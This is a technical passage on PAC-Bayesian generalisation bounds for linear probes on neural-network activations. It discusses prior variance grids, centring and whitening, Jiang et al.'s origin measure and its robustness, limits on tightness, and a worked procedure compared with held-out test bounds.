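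In regression, the prior variance also interacts with the size of the inputs. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, study a bound that divides the divergence by a parameter λ, so the divergence adds less to the bound when λ is larger. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ_P², they guarantee that an extra error term vanishes as the data grow if λ is below 1/(2ν₁σ_P²), where ν₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ. Doubling the prior standard deviation cuts this limit on λ by a factor of four, and so does doubling all the activations.

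The choice of σ_P also matters when users read a probe's scores as probabilities. Doubling w leaves the probe's decisions unchanged but raises a stated probability of 73% to 88%. The standard theorem applies to the squared error of the stated probability because that error lies between 0 and 1.

The error rate also depends on σ_P if the offset b does not scale with the weights. Suppose the prior is N(0, σ_P² I) for w but always N(0, 1) for b. Changing σ_P then changes the width of the prior on w relative to the prior on b, which amounts to setting the appended constant c from the previous section to 1/σ_P. Adding no noise to b is worse, because a posterior with one exact value of b has infinite divergence from the prior. Fixing c in advance avoids both problems.

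### Paying for a choice of variance

When σ_P does matter, the best value s² + ‖w‖²/d depends on the trained weights, so nobody can know it in advance. Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, solved this problem for small neural networks. They fixed a sequence of variances before seeing the data and assigned each its own failure probability. The j-th variance gets

δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²).

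These probabilities add up to δ, because the sum of 1/j² over all positive integers is π²/6. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can report the smallest. Using the j-th variance adds about 2 ln j + 0.5 nats to the bound's complexity term, or about 5 nats for the tenth.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the variances 0.1 exp(−j/100), each about 1% smaller than the one before. They treated the variance as continuous during training, then rounded it up or down to whichever neighbouring value in the sequence gave the smaller bound. Their starting variance of e⁻⁶ is near the 370th value, which incurs a penalty of about 12 nats. The networks they trained on true labels had divergences of 5,144 to 8,558 nats, so the penalty had little effect. The resulting bounds of 16%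 to 22%, on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, were among the first informative ones for networks with more weights than training examples.

For a probe with a divergence of 200 nats, a poorly chosen grid of prior variances can add more nats to the bound's complexity term than it removes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) spaces the variances by a factor of exp(1/d) and bounds the added term by 2 ln(6m + 3d). With m = 1,000 and d = 4,096, this is 19.6 nats, more than the 11 nats removed by using the optimal prior variance instead of setting it equal to the posterior variance.

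A much coarser grid is enough. If the prior variance is f times its best value, the divergence rises by

(d/2)(ln f + 1/f − 1),

which is about (d/4)(ln f)² for f close to 1. In 4,096 dimensions, variances 6% apart lose about one nat at most to rounding. About 220 of them cover a millionfold range, and sharing δ equally among them costs ln 220, or 5.4 nats. With 1,000 examples, the total of 6.4 nats adds only about half a percentage point to a limit near 20%. The grid is still standard practice in 2026. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, from *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization* (2025), uses it in a proof about a training method, as does *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026).

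Without this correction, the reported number is not a bound, because the prior depends on the training examples. *Fisher SAM* (2022) points out that, if tuning were unrestricted, the prior that minimises the divergence would be the posterior itself. For example, a probe might memorise 1,000 coin flips, with so little noise that its training error stays at zero. Setting the prior equal to the posterior would then give a divergence of zero and a supposed bound of 0.7% on the risk, although the true risk is 50%.

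Tuning only the variance does much less damage, because correcting for it with a valid grid would add only a few nats. A paper that omitted this correction has probably not reached a badly wrong conclusion. But the correction is so small that there is little excuse for omitting it, except when bounding a probe's error rate, which doesn't need it.

### Different variances in different directions

The noise can be larger in some directions than in others. Langford and Caruana gave each weight of their networks its own noise level. They increased the noise on one weight at a time until accuracy fell by a set amount, then rescaled all the noise levels together to bring the total loss of accuracy back to that amount. Weights that hardly affect the predictions can stay almost as noisy as the prior and so add little to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy found that this test fails in large networks,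 where single weights often have a negligible effect, and optimised all the noise levels by gradient descent instead.

A probe again has exact formulas. Let the posterior be N(w, S), where S is any positive definite covariance matrix, and let the prior be N(0, I). The randomised probe errs on an example with probability

Φ( −y w·x / √(xᵀSx) ),

and the divergence is

½[ tr S − d − ln det S + ‖w‖² ],

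where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and det the determinant. S can depend on the training examples without any correction, because it belongs to the posterior. The factor of two from the previous section still applies, since this posterior is also symmetric about w.

To find a good S, one can look for the smallest divergence at a given average value of xᵀSx. The solution has the same principal directions as the average of xxᵀ over the training activations. If ν_i is that matrix's eigenvalue in direction i, the noise variance there should be

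s_i² = 1/(1 + βν_i),

where β sets how strongly to suppress the noise. Directions in which the activations are large get less noise, and the others keep the width of the prior. One can try many values of β and report the best.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) derive a covariance of the same form for neural networks in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. In their method, a matrix A limits how much any change to the weights can alter the outputs, and AᵀA takes the place of the average of xxᵀ. Their worked cases require the limit to hold for every input up to a given length, including inputs unlike real data. For a single linear layer, this worst case is the same in every direction, so the best noise is too, and letting the noise variance differ between directions gains nothing. They mention that A could depend on the data but don't pursue it. For a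 probe, the exact error formula makes a worst-case limit unnecessary.

Unequal variances in the prior are harder to justify because the prior cannot depend on the training examples. *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (2022) takes a union bound over a finite set of Gaussian priors with different means and covariances. This adds only a small correction for a few candidates, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of free variances. With ten options for the variance of each of 4,096 weights, the correction is ln(10⁴⁰⁹⁶), or about 9,400 nats. Variances that match the activations therefore have to be fitted on other data.

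### Centring and whitening

Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the normalised margin if the appended constant c changes in proportion. The relative sizes of different features do affect it, as does any vector that all the activations share. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of an informative part of length 1 and a shared offset of length 10 at right angles to it, and that w has no component along the offset. The offset adds nothing to w·x but lengthens x from 1 to √101 ≈ 10.05, so every normalised margin shrinks about tenfold and r² must grow about a hundredfold to keep the training error the same. If the margins were 0.2 before the offset, the divergence rises from 72 to about 7,270 nats. For d = 4,096, even the optimal prior variance reduces this only to about 3,100 nats, which is far too large for a useful bound with 1,000 examples.

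Centring removes the problem. It subtracts an estimate μ of the mean activation from every x, and the probe can make the same decisions as before because

w·x + b = w·(x − μ) + (b + w·μ).

The new offset is b + w·μ, and the appended constant c should now match the typical length of the centred activations.

The estimate of μ should come from separate activations, which need no labels and are easy to collect by running the language model on other text. A poor estimate from these activations weakens the bound but does not invalidate it. The mean of 100 independent activations from the same distribution keeps the average squared length within about 1% of its minimum. Estimating μ from the training activations breaks the proof, even if their labels are not used. Each training example would then help define the features on which the probe is tested, so the training errors of a fixed weight vector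 would no longer be independent draws with mean R.

If separate activations are not available for centring, unequal noise in the posterior can give a bound nearly as tight. In the example above, reducing the noise variance along the shared offset from 1 to 0.001 adds about 3 nats to the divergence and cuts the variance of the score noise from 101 to 1.1. Making w longer by a factor of √1.1 compensates for the remaining noise. The divergence is then about 82 nats, and with 1,000 examples the bound on the randomised probe's risk is 11.3%, compared with 10.3% for perfectly centred activations. This seems the safer option for bounding a probe's error rate when it's unclear where the centring statistics came from.

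Whitening also multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in all directions. Using the prior N(0, I) after whitening is the same as using N(0, Σ⁻¹) on the weights before it, so whitening therefore amounts to choosing an anisotropic prior. Like μ, Σ has to come from separate activations.

Full whitening is a bad idea for a probe that points along a high-variance direction, though it can help one that relies on a direction with less than the average share of the variance. A typical squared margin on centred activations is about equal to the share of their total variance that lies along w. Margins of 0.2 correspond to a share of 4%, whereas the average share in 4,096 dimensions is 0.024%. Whitening gives every direction the same share, 1/d, so typical margins become 1/√d, or about 0.016. If every margin had this value, even 5,000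 examples would not bring the limit for the randomised probe below 50%.

A compromise is to use the separate activations to find their directions of greatest variance, keep the first 64, for example, and whiten only those. Typical margins are then about 1/√64 = 0.125, and r = 24 keeps the training error near 0.1%. With the optimal variance, the logarithmic formula gives a divergence of 74 nats, compared with 288 from r²/2. The compromise only works if those 64 directions contain the information that the probe needs.

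## What Jiang et al. (2019) measured and what carries over to probes

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang et al. (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers and measured how well over 40 quantities predict which networks generalise better. One of these, the origin measure, comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound with the prior N(0, σ²I), and it predicted generalisation fairly well. The same formula works for a probe, but some of its terms become unnecessary, and its rule for choosing the noise fails when the probe makes many training errors.

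### The networks

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and small networks based on a convolutional design called Network-in-Network. Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and gave each one three values:

- batch size: 32, 64 or 128 images
- dropout, the probability of switching off a unit during a training step: 0, 0.25 or 0.5
- depth: 2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers
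- width: 192, 384 or 768 channels
- optimiser: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, Adam or RMSProp
- learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on the squared length of the weights): three values each, tuned to the optimiser

Training one network per combination gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Five runs of this experiment, plus one on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, bring the total above 10,000.

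Jiang et al. trained each network until its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01. If they had used a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted their data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation. They excluded the networks that failed to reach the threshold, which were fewer than 5% of the total. The rest had training accuracy above 99%, so their generalisation gaps were almost the same as their test errors. Jiang et al. did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) because many networks could not reach the threshold with it.

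### Three ways to score a measure

A complexity measure μ gives each trained network a number, which should be larger when the generalisation gap g is larger. Kendall's rank coefficient τ tests this on pairs of networks:

τ = the average over all pairs of sign(μ₁ − μ₂) · sign(g₁ − g₂).

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the complexity measure orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly.

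The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs, most of which differ in several hyperparameters at once. A measure can therefore have a high τ even if it reflects only one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that perfectly reflects a network's depth but is random among networks of equal depth, which would have τ = 0.362 in their experiments.

The granulated score Ψ corrects for this. It is the mean of seven values of ψ. For example, ψ for the learning rate is the average of τ over all 729 groups of three networks that differ only in learning rate, with τ computed within each group. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11.

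The third score tests whether a measure is still informative once some hyperparameters are known. For a pair of networks, let V_μ record which one has the larger measure and V_g which one has the larger gap. Let U_S be the values of a set S of hyperparameters in both networks. The score is

K(μ) = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | U_S) / H(V_g | U_S),

where S contains at most two hyperparameters. H is the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, and I is the part of this uncertainty that the measure removes. K runs from 0 to 1. A measure that merely reflects the learning rate has a K of about 0, because it adds nothing once S includes the learning rate.

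Jiang and colleagues hoped K would help to separate causes of generalisation from correlates, though they call the granulated score only a "small step" towards this. K also doesn't depend on the sign of a relationship. A measure based on the largest singular values of the layers has τ = −0.537, so it usually ranks networks the wrong way round, but it has a higher K than the origin measure.

### Deriving the origin measure

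The derivation starts from the square-root form of the theorem. The prior is N(w₀, σ²I) and the posterior is N(w, σ²I), where w contains all the trained weights of the network and w₀ is a reference point. Because the two variances are equal, the KL divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). Setting w₀ to zero gives the origin measure, and setting it to the network's initial weights gives an initialisation-centred measure.

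Because Jiang and colleagues choose σ after training, they apply a union bound over fewer than 20,000 values fixed in advance. This adds ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9 to the logarithmic term, which they round up to 10. With w₀ = 0, the theorem becomes

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[ (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10) / (2(m − 1)) ].

Taking the factor of 2 out of the denominator would halve every term in the numerator. Jiang and colleagues halve only the first, which makes the bound a little looser but leaves it valid. The resulting numerator is the origin measure:

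μ = ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10.

Jiang et al. set δ to 0.01. The first term of μ is r²/4, where r = ‖w‖/σ is the weight-to-noise ratio. All the networks trained on CIFAR-10 have the same m and δ, so ranking them by μ is the same as ranking by r.

The bound in equation 47 of the paper has two misprints. The denominator m − 1 is missing under the square root, and the logarithm contains m/σ instead of m/δ. As printed, the equation gives a bound above 3 for any realistic σ, however much data there is. The origin measure is printed correctly two equations later, but the initialisation-centred measure also has m/σ instead of m/δ.

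### The search for σ

A larger σ lowers the measure but raises the training error of the randomised network. To compare networks fairly, Jiang and colleagues hold that error roughly constant by defining σ as the largest noise level at which the average training error, over random draws of the noise, is at most 0.1. The first term of the bound is then about the same for every network, so any difference between the networks' bounds comes from μ.

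Jiang et al. find σ by binary search. The algorithm tries the midpoint between a lower and an upper limit. It adds several draws of Gaussian noise to the trained weights, estimates the accuracy on random batches of training images, and averages the results. If accuracy has dropped by more than the target of 0.1, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit; otherwise, it becomes the new lower limit. The method assumes that error rises steadily with noise, which held for almost all of their networks.

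The search tries only a few values of σ, but the union bound must cover every value it could have tried. For instance, 14 rounds of halving could reach any of 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 midpoints, which is within the allowance of 20,000.

The published pseudocode needs a correction before use. It stops the search for σ as soon as the drop in accuracy is smaller than a tolerance, so a midpoint that barely affects accuracy would end the search immediately, and σ could be far too small. The intended rule is presumably to stop when the drop is within that tolerance of the target drop.

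Holding the error at 0.1 does not give the smallest bound for each network. Jiang and colleagues say that optimising the noise, as Dziugaite and Roy did, might produce better bounds and stronger correlations, but this required too much computation for thousands of networks.

### How well the measures ranked networks

The table gives the three scores on CIFAR-10. The last row is a baseline that ranks networks by their true generalisation gap plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

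| Measure | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin measure | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Initialisation-centred measure | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.003 |
| Length of the weights, ‖w‖, alone | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| 1/σ alone | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.034 |
| Noisy oracle (0.02) | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

The origin measure orders about 65% of all pairs correctly, and 68% of pairs that differ in one hyperparameter. Almost all of this accuracy comes from σ. The length of the weights alone does little better than chance, and dividing it by σ improves on 1/σ only slightly in Ψ and not at all in τ. The results therefore support the idea that networks which tolerate more noise generalise better, but give little support to the idea that networks closer to the origin do.

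The noisy oracle resembles a ranking based on 400 held-out images per network, because a test set of that size has a standard error of 0.02 at a test error of 20%. It is much better than the origin measure on all three scores. An oracle with noise of 0.05, which corresponds to 64 images, does better than the origin measure on τ (0.438) but not on Ψ (0.256).

The origin measure predicts the gap much better for some hyperparameters than for others. Its ψ is 0.705 for learning rate, 0.564 for weight decay, 0.546 for depth, 0.526 for batch size and 0.341 for optimiser. It is slightly negative for dropout and width. Jiang and colleagues also tested rules of thumb, such as that a higher learning rate or more dropout reduces the gap. The rule of thumb predicted the gap better than the origin measure did for every hyperparameter except the optimiser.

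The scores hardly changed when Jiang et al. repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.0025 in the origin measure's τ over five runs. On SVHN, the origin measure had a τ of 0.371 and a Ψ of 0.319. The initialisation-centred measure had almost the same τ, 0.369, but a Ψ of only 0.050. It was very good at detecting depth and poor at nearly everything else, which is the problem Ψ was designed to expose.

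None of these scores shows that a bound is tight, because multiplying a bound by a thousand would leave its τ, Ψ and K unchanged. The sharpness bound replaces average noise with the worst perturbation of a given size, so it should always be larger than the PAC-Bayesian bound, but it scores better, with a τ of 0.400 and a Ψ of 0.398. The best measure overall, with a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516, isn't a bound. It also uses worst-case perturbations, but scales them to the size of each weight.

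Jiang et al. report rankings rather than values of the bounds, and they say that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for modern networks. For their networks, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, the origin bound is lower than the error rate of random guessing only if r is below about 358.

### The same measure for a probe

For a probe, the search for σ needs no random draws. The largest acceptable σ corresponds to the smallest r that satisfies

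(1/m) Σᵢ Φ(−rγᵢ) ≤ 0.1.

Apart from the constant terms, the origin measure for a probe therefore depends only on its normalised margins. If every margin equals γ, then r = 1.28/γ and the first term of the measure is 0.41/γ².

Rescaling w leaves r unchanged but changes ‖w‖ and 1/σ, so for probes neither of those is meaningful unless the length of w is fixed. On linearly separable data, for example, logistic regression without a penalty makes w longer for as long as training continues. ‖w‖ grows and 1/σ shrinks towards zero, while r converges along with the direction of w. The strong results for 1/σ in the table are therefore no reason to use it for probes.

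The 10, which corrects for the choice of σ, can also be dropped for a probe's error rate, by the rescaling argument in the previous section. The networks did need this correction. Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalisation, which standardises each layer's outputs, into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure. This left offsets in every layer, and multiplying all the weights and offsets of a deep network by the same number can change its predictions.

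The choice between the origin and the initial weights made a large difference for the networks, but the two are the same for a probe whose training starts at zero. A random start is worse for the origin measure. Without a penalty, gradient descent changes w only along combinations of the training activations. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, about three quarters of the squared length of a random start lies outside those combinations and never changes. This part doesn't affect the scores on the training examples, but it makes w longer and so reduces the margins. Centring the prior on the initial weights would remove it from the divergence, but starting at zero is simpler.

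The rule of fixing the training error at 0.1 is convenient for ranking thousands of networks, but wasteful for bounding a single probe. Take the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, margins of 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The rule gives r = 6.4, and the limit on the randomised probe's risk then depends on the formula:

| Formula | r | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound with the origin measure | 6.4 | 27.4% |
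| The same without the 10 | 6.4 | 24.2% |
| Square-root form of the theorem | 6.4 | 22.3% |
| kl form of the theorem | 6.4 | 18.5% |
| kl form with the best r | 12 | 10.3% |

The largest improvement comes from searching over r, which takes almost no time for a probe.

### Probes with many training errors

The networks had training errors below 1%, but many probes fit their data less well, and for some of them no σ satisfies the definition. A misclassified example stays wrong under noise at least half the time, so a probe with a training error above 20% has an error under noise above the 10% limit at every σ. If the training error is between 10% and 20%, a valid σ exists only in unusual cases, where most of the misclassified examples lie very close to the decision boundary.

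The published algorithm instead searches for the noise that lowers the trained classifier's accuracy by 0.1. For the networks, this was practically the same as targeting a training error of 0.1. For a probe with a training error of 15%, the target is an error of 25%.

The next table shows the effect on r²/4, the part of the measure that varies. Correctly classified examples have margins of 0.2, and misclassified ones have margins of −0.2.

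| Training error | r²/4 when the error under noise is 10% | r²/4 when accuracy drops by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 9.3 |
| 9% | 31.7 | 8.5 |
| 15% | no valid σ | 7.1 |

The two rules rank the probes in opposite orders, and the algorithm makes the least accurate probe look the simplest. In the extreme case, where a probe's training error is above 40%, its accuracy will usually never drop by 10 points, because its error rate tends to 50% as the noise grows. The search then runs to its upper limit and returns the lowest possible measure.

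A bound computed with the algorithm's σ is still valid if it includes the actual training error under noise, which is 25% for the last probe in the table. It would be wrong to assume that this error is 10%, or to compare the measures without it. When probes differ in training error, it is safer to compare complete bounds, each computed at its own best r.

The published rankings carry over only weakly to probes. A linear probe has no depth, width or dropout, and logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so the optimiser, batch size and learning rate hardly matter if training runs to completion. Only weight decay has a direct counterpart, the penalty strength. The seven hyperparameters did not include choices that matter more for a probe, such as the layer or the number of examples.

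### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging over experiments. They argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in all the settings it is meant to cover, and that a good average can hide settings where the theory always fails.

They trained about 10,000 networks similar to those of Jiang and colleagues, varying learning rate, depth, width, dataset and the number of training images. They then took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten networks per setting, and calculated how often each of 24 measures predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. Each measure's final score was its worst result over all such pairs. Every measure, including the origin measure, was wrong every time on at least one pair.

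Taking the worst case over hundreds of comparisons is a severe test, and chance differences between similar networks could make it harsher. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discarded comparisons where the test set was too small to show which network was better. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths, because width made so little difference. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out this noise, so some of their scores for width may partly reflect it.

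In the later study, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training images, and some PAC-Bayesian measures did well over large parts of the range. But in comparisons between depths on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance, even on average, whereas Jiang et al. had found several that did well. The two studies used different ranges of depth, and most of Jiang et al.'s networks used dropout, while the later study's did not. Rankings of measures can evidently depend on such details, which is another reason not to expect them to hold for probes.

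Dziugaite and colleagues also discuss a linear classifier, the support vector machine. Training finds the shortest w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example. This constraint fixes the scale of w, so a short w means a wide margin, and some valid bounds on the risk grow with ‖w‖. Lengthening w after training changes such a bound but not the risk, so the length is informative only because of how training set it. Normalised margins avoid this problem.

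### Dependence on the data and the optimiser

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, point out that Jiang et al. also did not systematically vary the difficulty of the dataset or the number of training examples, and argue that a good theory should predict the effects of both.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested the origin measure on this point. They trained ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with training sets of different sizes. Test error was clearly different across the datasets, lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, but the origin measure was nearly the same for all three, with both Adam and SGD.

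They also followed the measure during training on FashionMNIST. With Adam, it kept rising after training accuracy reached 100%, although the test error hardly changed. With SGD, it stayed flat. Zhang and Louis call such measures fragile, because small changes in training can alter them without affecting the network's performance. They suggest that the problem is worse for measures based on a network's weights than for those based on the function it computes.

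A probe should be less vulnerable to this, because a deep network can compute the same function with many very different weights. In a probe without an offset, only the length of w is redundant in this way, provided the activations vary in every direction. Growth in that length is one likely cause of the rise under Adam, and it cannot affect the measure. Changes in the direction of w and a shared offset in the activations can still affect it.

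The measure also responds to at least one large difference in difficulty. r²/4 is about 411 for the earlier example of 1,000 activation vectors at right angles to each other with arbitrary labels, compared with 10.3 for margins of 0.2. This does not show that the measure can separate two real tasks of moderately different difficulty, which it failed to do for ResNet-50.

### Limits on tightness

Jiang and colleagues found no bound that was close to the true error for all their networks. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a related limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. When a model is overparameterised, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained classifier can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit far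 more label patterns than the data can rule out.

A probe with more dimensions than training examples illustrates the reason. Suppose there are 10,000 possible activation vectors, all at right angles to one another, each with a fixed label chosen by a coin flip. One algorithm produces a probe that is right on the 1,000 training examples and on about half of the rest, so its risk is about 45%. Another happens to produce a probe that is right on all 10,000, so its risk is zero. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the two probes. A bound that depends only on the training set and w must therefore either fail for the first probe or be very loose for the second.

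Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain distributions, even a bound that takes the algorithm into account cannot be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. These results rule out a formula that is tight for every probe and task, though a bound could still be tight for a particular probe on a particular task.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) show in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, the smallest value any posterior can achieve depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. The bound can be small only if the prior gives enough probability to classifiers with low training error.

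Any posterior with zero training error has a divergence from the prior of at least −ln p, where p is the prior probability of fitting all the training examples. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, such a posterior can give an error bound of 10% only if p is at least e⁻⁹⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴³. But if a probe's 1,000 activation vectors are orthogonal, a draw from the origin-centred prior is equally likely to produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ label patterns, so p is e⁻⁶⁹³. The best bound with zero training error is then 50.4%, whatever the shape of the posterior.

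### Turning any measure into a bound

Many of the quantities that Jiang and colleagues tested are not bounds. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, found a way to build a valid bound from almost any measure μ. They draw a single classifier h from a posterior, known as a Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−μ(h)). Classifiers with a low measure are therefore the most likely. They also draw a reference classifier h′ from the prior. If the prior is uniform on a bounded set, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and both draws,

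kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ ( μ(h′) − μ(h) + ln(8√m/δ²) ) / m.

Here μ can depend on the training set and need not be related to generalisation. If μ predicts generalisation poorly, the bound still holds, but h will probably be a poor classifier or μ(h′) − μ(h) will be large. To guarantee a risk below 10% with m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, this difference can be at most about 94.

The guarantee covers only a classifier drawn from this distribution, so it does not cover a probe fitted by logistic regression, which does not draw its weights at random. Viallard and colleagues relate the distribution to a training method that adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, which yields approximate draws. Inserting the origin measure of an existing probe w into the formula does not give a bound for w. If μ is minus the logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on w, the posterior is that Gaussian,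 but the guarantee then applies to a noisy copy of the probe, as with the disintegrated bounds described earlier.

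## Calculating a bound and checking it against the alternatives

Anyone who has a probe's training activations can compute its PAC-Bayesian bound in seconds. The bound may not be useful, though, because a few hundred held-out labelled examples usually give a much tighter bound on the risk.

### The procedure

1. Choose δ, the layer, the appended constant c and any centring of the activations without using the training examples. Count m as the number of independent examples, so that 50 tokens from one prompt count once.
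2. Train the probe by any method, with any penalty strength.
3. Compute the normalised margin γᵢ of every training example.
4. For each r on a fine grid, say from 1 to 100 in steps of 0.5, compute the training error of the randomised probe, R̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(−rγᵢ), and the complexity term, K = (r²/2 + ln(2√m/δ))/m.
5. Find the largest p for which kl(R̂, p) ≤ K. Start with the interval from R̂ to 1 and halve it 30 times, keeping the half that contains the answer.
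6. Take the smallest p on the grid. This is the limit for the randomised probe. Double it for the fixed probe.
7. Report m, δ, r, R̂ and the divergence next to the limit, so that readers can repeat the calculation.

Some papers replace the bisection in step 5 with a formula. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) proves the tightest of these for small training errors: p is at most R̂ + K + √(2R̂K). In the example below, this formula gives 19.6%, while bisection gives 16.0%. The formula is useful for training by gradient descent, but bisection is better for the final number.

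### An idealised example

Suppose a probe is trained on m = 2,000 examples, each with a normalised margin of 0.1, and let δ = 0.05. The probe therefore makes no training errors. Real margins vary, but using equal ones makes the figures easy to check.

With the square-root form of the theorem, the limit is lowest near r = 16. The randomised probe then misclassifies Φ(−1.6) = 5.5% of the training examples and the divergence is 128 nats. The logarithmic term is ln(2,000/0.05) = 10.6, so the limit is

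0.055 + √(138.6/3,998) = 0.241.

The kl form gives its lowest limit with less noise, near r = 21, where the training error is Φ(−2.1) = 1.8% and the divergence is 220.5 nats. Adding the logarithmic term of 7.5 and dividing by 2,000 gives K = 0.114. The largest p with kl(0.018, p) ≤ 0.114 is 0.160, and doubling it gives a limit of 31.9% on the fixed probe's error.

Jiang and colleagues choose the noise that brings the training error to 10%, which here means r = 12.8, and set δ = 0.01. The origin measure is 41.1 + 12.2 + 10 = 63.3, and the bound is 0.1 + √(63.3/1,999) = 0.278. The stricter δ raises the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points.

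Only a smaller divergence could improve the 16.0% bound by much. In 4,096 dimensions, the best prior variance lowers the bound to 15.4%. Proving the theorem without the 2√m inside the logarithm would lower it by about 0.2 percentage points.

The next table repeats the calculation for narrower and wider margins.

| Margin of every example | Jiang et al. recipe | Square-root form | kl form | Fixed probe (kl form doubled) |
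|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40.5% | 38.7% (r = 22) | 35.0% (r = 27) | 69.9% |
| 0.1 | 27.8% | 24.1% (r = 16) | 16.0% (r = 21) | 31.9% |
| 0.2 | 22.7% | 14.6% (r = 10) | 6.1% (r = 13) | 12.2% |

At a margin of 0.05, the bound for the fixed probe is vacuous on a balanced task, even though the probe makes no training errors.

Equal margins are also the most favourable case. Φ(−rγ) is convex for positive γ, so spreading positive margins around the same mean can only raise the average error. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean γ̄ and standard deviation τ, the training error of the randomised probe is Φ(−rγ̄/√(1 + r²τ²)). With γ̄ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the fixed probe makes 2.3% training errors. The limit for the randomised probe rises from 16.0% to 25.1% (at r = 17), and the doubled limit is just over 50%. Plugging a real probe's average margin into the table would therefore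 be a mistake.

### A held-out bound from the same data

The same 2,000 examples could instead be split into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. Suppose the probe makes 8 errors on the 400. If its risk is p, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The 95% upper limit on p is the largest value for which 8 or fewer errors have a probability of at least 5%, which is 3.6%. This limit applies to the fixed probe, so it needs no doubling.

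The Chernoff test-set bound has a simpler formula. Solving kl(8/400, p) = ln(1/0.05)/400 for p above 8/400 gives a bound of 4.2%. The equation has the same form as the PAC-Bayesian theorem, but without the divergence between posterior and prior or the factor 2√m.

The gap between the held-out limit of 3.6% and the PAC-Bayesian limit of 31.9% does not depend much on the assumed 8 errors. The probe would have to make about 112 errors on the 400 held-out examples for the two limits to match. Even eight held-out examples with no errors would give a limit of 31.2%. For a probe with 2,000 labelled examples and margins near 0.1, the origin-centred bound gives a much weaker guarantee than a held-out test.

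Unlike the PAC-Bayesian bound, the held-out limit needs a correction if someone picks the best of several probes on the same 400 examples. For 20 probes, the correction is to divide δ by 20, which adds only about 3 nats to ln(1/δ), compared with a divergence of 220 nats in the PAC-Bayesian bound.

### When labelled examples are scarce

The main argument for training on all the data is that holding some out makes the probe worse. The effect is small with thousands of examples but can be large with 30.

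Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested how tight each bound could be in principle, using artificial classification tasks with one input and 30 or 60 examples. Their classifiers were linear in a set of learned features, with Gaussian priors and posteriors, so the exact error formula for a randomised probe also applied to them. They trained networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce the priors, the posteriors and the form of the theorem that made the average bound smallest. They then compared the resulting bounds on 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1.

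The best PAC-Bayesian bounds, which used 40% of the examples to choose the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The tightest bound overall was the binomial test-set bound with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, but its classifier had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian classifier at the same split.

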